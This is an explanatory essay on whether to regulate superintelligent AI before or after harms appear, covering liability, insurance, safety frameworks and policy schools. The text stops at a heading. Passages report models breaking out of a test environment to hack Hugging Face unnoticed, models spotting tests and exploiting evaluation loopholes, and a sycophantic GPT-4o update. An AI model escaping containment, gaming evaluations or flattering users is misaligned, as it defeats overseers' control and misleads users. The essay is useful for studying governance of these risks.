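# Governing superintelligent AI: regulating after harms appear or before

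## What regulating superintelligence involves, and the choice between waiting and acting early

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. No company has released such a system, and nobody knows when one will exist, but governments have to decide now how to regulate the work that leads to it. Some people think governments should wait for harms to appear and correct them as they come, which is how much of the law on new products developed. Others want rules in force beforehand, because a superintelligent system that went wrong might leave no chance to correct it. They worry about deliberate misuse and about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

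Any rule that a government writes today applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text or code and operating a computer, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Some definitions also require that the model could be dangerous. *Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) quotes one by Markus Anderljung and colleagues that covers "highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities". Under that definition, a regulator must judge that a model might be dangerous before calling it a frontier model. Defining the term by capability alone leaves that judgment open, which is useful when people disagree about the danger.

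### Capabilities in December 2026, and a change of name

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) that AI could do software tasks that take a person more than an hour, and that it expected AI to do tasks of days or weeks soon. As of December 2026, the strongest public models often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. They work alone or in large teams as agents, which are programs that plan and act on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI had also expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, but during the year AI solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, which is an early and partial form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI.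 These companies also have stronger models that they have not released. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called AI performance "jagged" because leading systems excelled at hard tasks but failed at some simple ones. Those gaps have since narrowed but not closed.

American official documents now use the word "superintelligence" in a different sense. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the same day. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order applies the new name to whatever US law already defines as AI. The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts old rules, contracts and grants.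 It also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. A week before the signing, Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'* that the label was already "an existing term of art".

Federal texts therefore need careful reading. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), dated 2 June, still has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports on a group, led by the director of national intelligence, that has the new term in its name. The labels differ because of their dates and don't indicate how capable the AI is. A federal rule on "Super Intelligence" could apply to an ordinary chatbot that a ban on superintelligence in the older sense would not cover.

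### Three choices in any rule

The dispute over whether to regulate superintelligent AI before or after harm involves three decisions that people often treat as one: when a rule applies, what evidence it is based on, and who sets the safeguard.

A rule can apply before harm occurs and still be based on earlier harm. Fire codes require builders to put in exits before anyone moves in, but cities wrote those codes after buildings burned. Similarly, iterative regulation, in which a government makes and revises rules in small steps in response to observed harms and evidence from use, can produce many rules that bind a developer before release. Anticipatory regulation differs in that the government imposes a rule because it foresees a harm that has not yet occurred.

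Forecasts can also move companies without any law. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated a frontier safety framework that year, a developer's own policy tying safeguards to the dangerous capabilities of its models. Combining the three choices gives eight kinds of rule:

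| When the rule applies, and on what grounds | The state sets the safeguard | The developer sets the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, because of harms already observed | A fire code for new buildings | A company's block on sexual images of real people, after earlier tools produced them |
| Before harm, because of a forecast | Pre-release approval: a model must pass tests or an audit before its release | The extra safeguards of 2025 against help with biological weapons |
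| After harm, because of harms already observed | Damages for an injury that a model caused | The closure of accounts that committed fraud |
| After harm, because of a forecast | A suspension rule, ready in advance, that takes effect after a specified incident | A company's plan, ready before launch, to withdraw a model after a serious incident |

Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends "if-then" rules for public bodies, under which certain capabilities or patterns of incidents automatically lead to independent review, tighter access or suspension. The "if" part is a trigger: a capability, test result or event, fixed in advance, that brings a stricter rule into force. Officials write all such rules based on a forecast, but a rule triggered by a test result may apply before anyone is hurt, while one triggered by an incident applies only afterwards.

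Real arrangements do not always fit a single cell. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four groups, from unacceptable to minimal risk, and attaches different duties to each. Disclosure laws make developers publish safety plans and report incidents but let them choose their own safeguards. Six companies agreed to police themselves in the White House Accord, which they signed on the day of the renaming order, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Who checks a safeguard is a separate question, since an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company) could work under a statute or under a company's own policy.

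### Why the timing is hard

The best-known account of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that avoiding a technology's harms takes both knowledge of its effects and the ability to change it, and that people rarely have both at once. Early on, they can still change the technology but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. However, in a passage that Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it at scale and embed it in social and economic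 life. These steps also make the technology expensive to change.

Collingridge concluded from his dilemma that society should choose technologies it can still correct after a mistake, rather than that it should control technologies early. Genus and Stirling describe ways to do this, including keeping several technical options open, making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI does badly by that last standard. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, and developers have announced data-centre investments in the hundreds of billions. Some releases are also irreversible. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall them. Collingridge's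 reasoning therefore gives no general answer on timing, but it does suggest that rules about irreversible steps should come earlier than other rules.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and to learn from them. He mostly favoured resilience. He argued that a society that tries to prevent every conceivable danger will spend heavily on some that never arrive and still miss others that nobody imagined. If it also demands proof of safety before any trial, it loses what it would have learned from the trial, including better ways of being safe. Wildavsky accepted anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Fourie raises a similar concern about forgone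 benefits in the current debate, objecting that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for assessing a system's benefits to society alongside its risks.

Resilience takes work, which for Bengio and colleagues includes strengthening critical infrastructure, developing tools to detect AI-generated content, and building institutions able to respond to new threats. OpenAI's model for it is cybersecurity, where software, standards, monitoring and emergency teams reduced the internet's risks to a tolerable level without eliminating them. Resilience is harder to rely on for superintelligence, because a society has to survive its errors in a condition to learn from them. Someone can therefore accept Wildavsky's argument for chatbots and reject it for superintelligence without contradiction. Much then depends on whether there is first a warning shot, a limited failure that reveals the possibility of a much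 worse one.

The precautionary principle is the usual name for the opposite inclination, but people use it for two very different rules. Under the weak form, which appears in the United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of grave or permanent harm should not put off cost-effective precautions merely because the science is unsettled. They still have to weigh costs. The strong form reverses the burden of proof, so that nobody may introduce a technology until its developers show that it will do no harm. Critics answer that no developer could ever show this, and that blocking a technology also does harm by withholding its benefits. These objections make the strong form seem hard to defend as a general rule, but they barely apply to the weak form. A law can also take a middle course by reversing the burden of proof for one named danger, for example by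 requiring evidence that a model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Such evidence is difficult to produce, but much less difficult than proof that the model will do no harm at all.

The problem's current name, the evidence dilemma, comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report recommends no policy, but its findings suggest that the dilemma is worse for AI than for the technologies Collingridge had in mind.

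One reason is that AI is improving so quickly that a careful study of a model's effects on society will usually appear after the model is out of date. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops in December 2025, reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. Models now often finish a day's work, although "often" and "reliably" are different standards, so the figures are not directly comparable. The other reason is that waiting may not supply the missing knowledge, whereas Collingridge could assume that time would reveal a technology's effects. Models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

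The dilemma is harder for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues found robust evidence on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, while the case for risks from future capabilities rested on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They wrote before OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems in 2026. Xavier proposes safeguards now for documented harms, and monitoring with triggers for emerging ones. This is sensible, but Xavier did not test the scheme, and a trigger helps only if somebody detects the capability or incident that should set it off.

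### Two schools of thought

In a November 2025 statement, OpenAI set out the dispute in unusually plain terms. In the first view, AI is a "normal technology" that will progress as earlier technological revolutions did, from the printing press to the internet. People and institutions will have time to adapt, and the conventional tools of public policy should work. For this case, OpenAI advises governments to promote innovation, protect the privacy of conversations with AI and defend against misuse. It wants minimal new regulatory burdens on AI about as capable as the systems of that time, and no patchwork of 50 state laws. In the second view, superintelligence develops and spreads at a speed humanity has not seen before. OpenAI would then keep most of the same policies, but it doubts that typical regulation could achieve much. It would have developers work closely with the executive branch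 and with agencies of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

OpenAI has an interest in the answer, and under both views its 2025 products would avoid most new regulation. Its advice about "today's" capability levels does not automatically apply to the models of December 2026. But the company went further than the first view requires. It called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic, asked whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to self-improvement, and wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to "robustly align and control them".

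The account shows that much of the disagreement is factual and concerns how fast AI will change relative to the institutions around it. But agreeing on the speed would not settle the policy. Someone who expects gradual change can still want governments to require approval before release, as they do for new medicines. A ban can also be opposed by people who expect rapid change, for instance because they doubt that other countries would observe it.

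Proposals accordingly spread well beyond two camps. The literature review *Advanced AI governance* catalogues ideas that range from applying existing law and improving safety practices inside companies to licensing regimes and temporary or permanent pauses. Five positions cover most of that range:

1. Governments should regulate step by step, using existing law and small revisions to correct harms as they appear.
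2. Developers should set most safeguards themselves, because they know their systems best and can change a safeguard faster than a legislature can.
3. Governments should require disclosure now and prepare stricter rules in advance, with triggers to bring them into force.
4. Governments should require approval before release and practise pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development.
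5. Governments should prohibit superintelligence, at least until there is good reason to think that people could control it.

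## The case for regulating step by step, after harms appear

Supporters of iterative regulation disagree about how powerful AI will become. The best-known statement of their position is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades, but they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that superintelligence was 80 to 90 per cent likely within 20 years, but that most proposals for governing it were still premature. People can therefore take superintelligence seriously and still favour waiting, although one of the main arguments for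 waiting, that AI will spread slowly through the economy, is much weaker if superintelligence comes soon.

### Why slow diffusion would leave time

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Each stage can move only so fast. Electric power produced little visible gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study from August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours on it. Those figures are now old, but the argument holds as long as there is a lasting gap between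 trying a tool and depending on it.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) restates the thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers create it. If so, policymakers have many chances to intervene after a new capability appears and before it has effects, and can worry less about how fast capabilities grow. The guide adds that a breakthrough announced the next day should not make anyone more sceptical of this view. The thesis is therefore hard to refute with test scores, but rapid adoption of AI in consequential work would count against it, as would serious harm from a model that nobody had deployed.

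Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, reaches a similar policy for different reasons. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects a gap, probably of years, between AI matching human workers and surpassing them. He thinks policy on superintelligence becomes workable only during that gap. Before then, he argues, experts will not see far enough ahead to write informed rules, and voters and politicians will not take drastic measures seriously until human-level AI has visibly disrupted their lives. In the meantime, he wants governments to prepare for job losses, spread access to AI among countries and train officials who understand it.

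Leicht acknowledges that his argument does not suit people who expect a rapid intelligence explosion. He also recognizes a second difficulty, because he expects the period after human-level AI to be a terrible time to make policy, with mass unemployment, fear of war and institutions that cannot keep up. He concludes that governments should strengthen those institutions first. One could equally conclude that governments should settle a few basic rules while politics is still calm.

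### Regulators do not know enough

Ball favors waiting mainly because he is unsure how AI will develop. He does not know whether AI companies will resemble utilities selling a commodity or Standard Oil, the trust that dominated American oil, and each outcome would call for different laws. He entered the field to defend open-source AI, because wide access might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, but he allows that it might turn out to be terrible. He accepts small steps now but not ambitious ones.

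Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters have only personal judgment to rely on when they estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

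Ignorance alone is not a reason for inaction, though. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND also starts from deep uncertainty but recommends that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. It calls for tools for monitoring the most advanced systems, technology for verifying international agreements, regulatory expertise and emergency plans. A government could adopt all of these without committing to a particular theory of the danger, and most are compatible with Ball's small steps.

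### Early rules aim at the wrong target

Some early proposals applied to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Ball expects such thresholds to become outdated and would rather regulate the companies that develop the models. He also worries that lawmakers will focus on rogue AI and neglect the concentration of power, which he thinks is the bigger problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that safeguards against misuse belong in the model. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into giving up a password. The criminal may ask a model to summarise the person's public posts and then write a persuasive email. Neither request is harmful in itself, and the model cannot distinguish a fraud from a marketing campaign, so a rule strict enough to stop the criminal would also block the marketer. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training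 work against messages written by people or by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on those defences instead.

This argument is convincing for misuse made up of ordinary steps, but less so for misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own aims and doesn't require a criminal to combine those steps. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that secure infrastructure would also protect against a misaligned system. This is partly true, but the protection depends on the defences being stronger than the system's ability to get past them.

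### Rules outlive their reasons and protect incumbents

Ball argues that "regulation invites path dependency" because once a rule exists, companies, courts and agencies organise themselves around it, which makes it hard to change. He gives an example from his time in government. Legislators wrote American freedom-of-information law, which lets the public request official records, long before anyone could ask a chatbot for advice. Young officials who don't want their questions to become public records now use AI on their personal accounts, which makes government less transparent.

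Early AI rules could freeze categories in the same way. If a law classes all AI in insurance or hiring as high-risk, it covers both a program that rejects applicants and one that reads scanned forms. If its only categories are "fully automated" and "not fully automated" decisions, companies have no reason to develop human oversight that falls in between. Narayanan and Kapoor object most strongly to licences for building powerful models. A large company can afford a licence but a new competitor may not, so fewer companies would control the market. Many products would then depend on a few models and share their weaknesses, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Microsoft Windows. Licensing would also reduce the number of outside researchers who could study the models closely.

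Doing nothing can also entrench a bad arrangement. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that social media companies arguably neglected safety, that competition made this worse, and that regulators were slow to act. They attribute part of the difference from transport to evidence, since people can usually tell when a vehicle has failed, but researchers still dispute what social media does to its users. They therefore want governments to collect evidence on AI early and accept transparency requirements for that purpose.

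### Use reveals risks that forecasts miss

Tests before release have missed basic faults. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, by which time the doctor already suspected an infection. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently did not expect conversations of more than a few turns, and it behaved bizarrely in longer ones.

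Effects on society are even harder to predict. The September 2025 guide notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that flattering chatbots reinforce, surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many people had expected soon, had not happened. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence soon, made remarkably accurate predictions in 2021 about the technology of the following years, but has conceded that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

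The evidence supports monitoring AI after release at least as much as it supports having no rules before release. Hospitals could have demanded a trial of Epic's tool on their own patients before relying on it. Learning from use also requires that people can still correct a failure after it happens, and critics deny that they could with superintelligence.

### The instruments

Waiting for harm is not the same as having no law. A government that regulates step by step can use several instruments:

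- Existing sector law applies to AI wherever AI enters a regulated activity. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices whether or not they contain AI.
- Legislators and agencies can amend the rules after an incident. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.
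- Tort law lets injured people sue for damages, and liability insurance spreads the cost and gives an insurer a reason to check safeguards.
- Public investment in defence makes attacks and accidents less damaging, whatever caused them.

Clear rules can also help a technology spread. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that registered drones and certified pilots multiplied after the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones in 2016.

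### How liability deters a developer, and where it fails

Tort liability seems well suited to this approach because it requires no regulator to choose a safeguard. A developer that knows it will have to pay for the harm it causes compares the cost of each precaution with the damages it would avoid. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage, and a $50 million safeguard would cut its yearly probability from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The safeguard reduces expected damages by $90 million a year, so a developer liable for those damages will buy it.

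Let *c* be what a developer spends on precautions, *p*(*c*) the resulting probability of an accident, and *H* the harm an accident would cause. The best level of spending for society minimises *c* + *p*(*c*)*H*. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so it has the same aim. Under negligence, the more common standard, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, and a court has to decide what was reasonable.

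The calculation fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A firm with assets *A* cannot pay more than *A*, so it minimises *c* + *p*(*c*)*A* instead. For example, a $5 billion safeguard might again cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the company is worth $100 billion, the safeguard would reduce society's expected losses by $9 billion a year but the company's by only $900 million, so the company would not buy it. If the catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the courts, nobody would collect any compensation.

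*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes that courts collect for the catastrophe in advance. They would award punitive damages (money beyond the victim's own loss) in near misses, where an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. In the example, the company could never pay $900 billion of the loss from a catastrophe, and a 1 per cent chance of that loss amounts to $9 billion a year. If the company's systems cause three near misses in a typical year, a court could add $3 billion to the damages in each. A safeguard that prevents nine tenths of both near misses and catastrophes would then save the company $8.1 billion in punitive damages as well as the original $900 million. The total saving of $9 billion equals society's gain, so the company would buy the safeguard.

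The example assumes that the same precautions prevent both kinds of accident. If they don't, a developer can prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Weil would therefore award higher damages when the missing precaution would also have reduced the large risk. Ball lends the assumption some support when he says that many technical fixes for chatbots that fail suicidal teenagers resemble those for AI that could help someone make a biological weapon.

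Weil's remedy faces legal obstacles. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has discouraged awards of ten or more times the victim's loss. More fundamentally, the court must estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify that kind of estimate. The remedy therefore requires forecasting, when the appeal of regulating after harms appear was that it did not. It also does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

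Weil would also make insurance compulsory, with more cover for more dangerous systems. An insurer that charges careless developers more gives them a reason to improve before anyone is hurt, and it learns about risks from claims across many companies. But insurers need losses that are frequent enough to price and independent enough to spread. One flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, and no insurer can offer unlimited cover. Ball told Wiblin that one can "definitely" hold that markets, insurance and liability will not deal efficiently with very unlikely catastrophes, and that government is best placed to address them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer liability to precaution, but they too note that it can be unclear who caused a harm and that liability can discourage development.

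### Iterative deployment

OpenAI applies much the same reasoning to engineering and calls its practice iterative deployment. The company releases a model, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes what goes wrong, then widens access or releases a stronger model. In 2019 it published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, beginning with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn in private, and that many small steps give institutions time to adapt that one large step would not.

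Correcting faults after they appear has worked in some cases. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI's standard evaluations had not caught the problem, but users noticed within days and the company withdrew the update.

The company could do so because the model ran on its own computers, whereas other people can run an open-weight model on theirs. A company also learns nothing from iterative deployment about the stronger models it does not release. OpenAI said in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift, in which case it would significantly change its plans.

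### Resilience policy and the charge of "regulatory nihilism"

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience more than on any other policy. They want to make shocks, such as the theft of a powerful model, less likely to cause harm, and to limit any harm that results. They would protect the free press and other foundations of democracy, fund research on risks, hire technical experts into government, set up early-warning systems, require reports of serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. These measures would be useful whatever AI becomes. They also want open models and several competing regulators, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously while preparing to change course.

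Much of this list is rules that would apply before any catastrophe, so supporters of resilience and supporters of disclosure laws are closer than their labels suggest. Ball opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but a year later he supported its successor SB 53, a disclosure law, after new "reasoning" models impressed him. Spending on defence appeals even to people who don't see AI as a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country that slowed its defences would be exposed to adversaries who did not slow down.

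OpenAI published its own resilience programme in April 2026, a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes ideas such as public wealth funds and a shorter working week. In introducing these economic proposals, OpenAI said that "incremental policy updates won't be enough" on the way to superintelligence. It called its ideas early and exploratory, and offered research grants of up to $100,000.

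Critics doubted OpenAI's commitment to the ideas more than the ideas themselves. Leicht called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (quoted in Goldman (2026), *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He meant that social changes this large won't happen unless somebody fights for them, so a company that proposes them without fighting for them leaves AI with hardly any regulation in practice. He wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind the programme. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI thought the paper improved on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reporting. But he noted that Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, had campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Leicht himself advises preparing society first, but by his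 argument resilience is a serious alternative to regulation only if someone pays for it and gets it through a legislature.

### Since the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an offline test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No employee had told them to, and nobody at OpenAI knew for several days, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. The incident counts against the thesis that risks arise from deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to consequential ones, but these models gained access without anyone's permission. In the thesis's favour, the models got in through a software flaw, and resilience policy would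 pay for finding and closing such flaws.

Much of the industry responded along those lines. Dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open-source cyberdefence tools, and many of them signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo reports that observers place such models three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. If so, defenders have only months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities. Klonick revived the argument about wrong targets in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), contending that self-serving hype about the breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

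In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI learned to improve itself. Narayanan's most important concession came shortly before OpenAI disclosed the hack, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk he published on 13 July. He defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He added that he was not losing sleep over it. In October he still argued, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), that past technologies offer a road map for AI.

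By November Narayanan and Kapoor had founded a research organisation with Rishi Bommasani, partly to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that people and organisations will limit the speed of change more than AI's capabilities will, and that resilience must become central. They grant that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they criticise those who treat slower capability gains as the main route to safety. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They distinguish such work from tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced fastest, so the year's mathematical proofs do not contradict their result. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

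## The case for leaving safeguards mainly to developers

If governments wait for harms before writing rules, somebody has to choose the safeguards in the meantime. Today that is mostly the companies that build the models, and supporters of developer-led safety think this arrangement should last. They accept that fraud and negligence law applies to AI companies, but they don't want officials deciding how a company must test a model or when it may release one.

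Supporters of this approach argue that developers know their models best. A developer follows a model through training and sees versions that it never releases, while an outsider usually sees only the finished product. The developer can also stop a training run, limit who uses a model or take one offline, and it can act faster than a legislature. OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days, whereas the EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. Developers also have a reason to be careful, because a company whose model causes a disaster will lose customers, staff and investors, and will probably bring on the regulation it hoped to avoid.

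The points about knowledge, control and speed are hard to dispute, but they show only that developers have to carry out the safeguards. Airlines, for example, maintain their own aircraft to standards that governments set. The case for letting developers also decide how strict the safeguards are depends on their self-interest. That self-interest is weakest for the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

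### The race to the top, and "accepting responsibility"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can strengthen that self-interest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and market-like pressures push the others to copy it. Recruitment is his main example. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

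The history of frontier safety frameworks partly supports him. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later and Google DeepMind the next spring. But governments were also pressing companies to act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft promised to set risk thresholds and to halt development of models they could not make safe, according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*. Diplomacy as well as competition therefore contributed to the later frameworks.

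Recruits and customers can also reward only what they can see. They can tell whether a company publishes a risk report, but not whether its staff tried hard to find a dangerous ability before writing it. A race to the top may therefore spread visible practices faster than effective ones. Amodei also admits that the race works best when the careful company is in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety.

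David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, defends industry responsibility without relying on a virtuous leader. In his view, companies should answer for their own products, and the government should publicly hold them to it. When six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, Sacks declared that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, and Basu reports that he treated the matter as settled. Amodei, who also signed, called the accord "a start". He wants voluntary practice to show what a law could later require, while Sacks thinks it makes such a law largely unnecessary.

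### How a frontier safety framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, shows the usual design. It applies to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and for each of them the company works through the same steps:

1. It defines thresholds. In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning someone with basic technical training, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do the whole job without human help.
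2. It tests the model. Staff run automated tests and, where those raise concern, slower trials with experts, then write up what the model can do.
3. It applies safeguards. A model at "High" needs protection against misuse and theft before OpenAI deploys it. A model at "Critical" needs safeguards during development as well.
4. It decides. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership takes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

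In July 2025 OpenAI applied the "High" rules in biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. The company chose not to wait for definitive proof that the model could help a novice do severe harm. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, a second model checked those for dangerous content, and OpenAI could close the accounts of people who sought it.

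But OpenAI writes the threshold, runs the test and judges the result, and thresholds are often vague enough for that judgment to matter. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. When informed people disagree like this about a company's own policy, the company's interpretation prevails.

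### What developers changed in 2025 and 2026

The main developers all published or revised a framework in this period, and the changes did not go in one direction.

| Developer | Date | Notable change |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | February 2025 | First framework, with a promise to stop developing a model whose "critical" risk it could not reduce |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, and allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones |
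| xAI | August 2025 | Made release conditional on a model being dishonest less than half the time on one test of honesty |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation and resistance to human control, and extended some safety reviews to large internal deployments |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Gave up its general promise to pause when safeguards fell behind, and began publishing regular risk reports |

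Anthropic's change was the most significant, because its 2023 policy had been the model for the rest. Under that policy, the company would pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safeguards. Under the 2026 version, it promises to delay only if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

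Kaplan reasonably argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will build the most powerful models. OpenAI's clause about rivals rests on the same reasoning, although OpenAI also promised to announce any such change publicly and to make it only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. But the two revisions complicate the argument for a race to the top, because companies that watch each other closely enough to copy a safeguard will also notice when a rival does without it, and both companies have now written that possibility into their policies.

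Amodei's own proposals suggest that voluntary action has limits. Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he called for the whole industry to slow down and said that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that all want to slow down may need a government's permission to do it together.

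### The White House Accord

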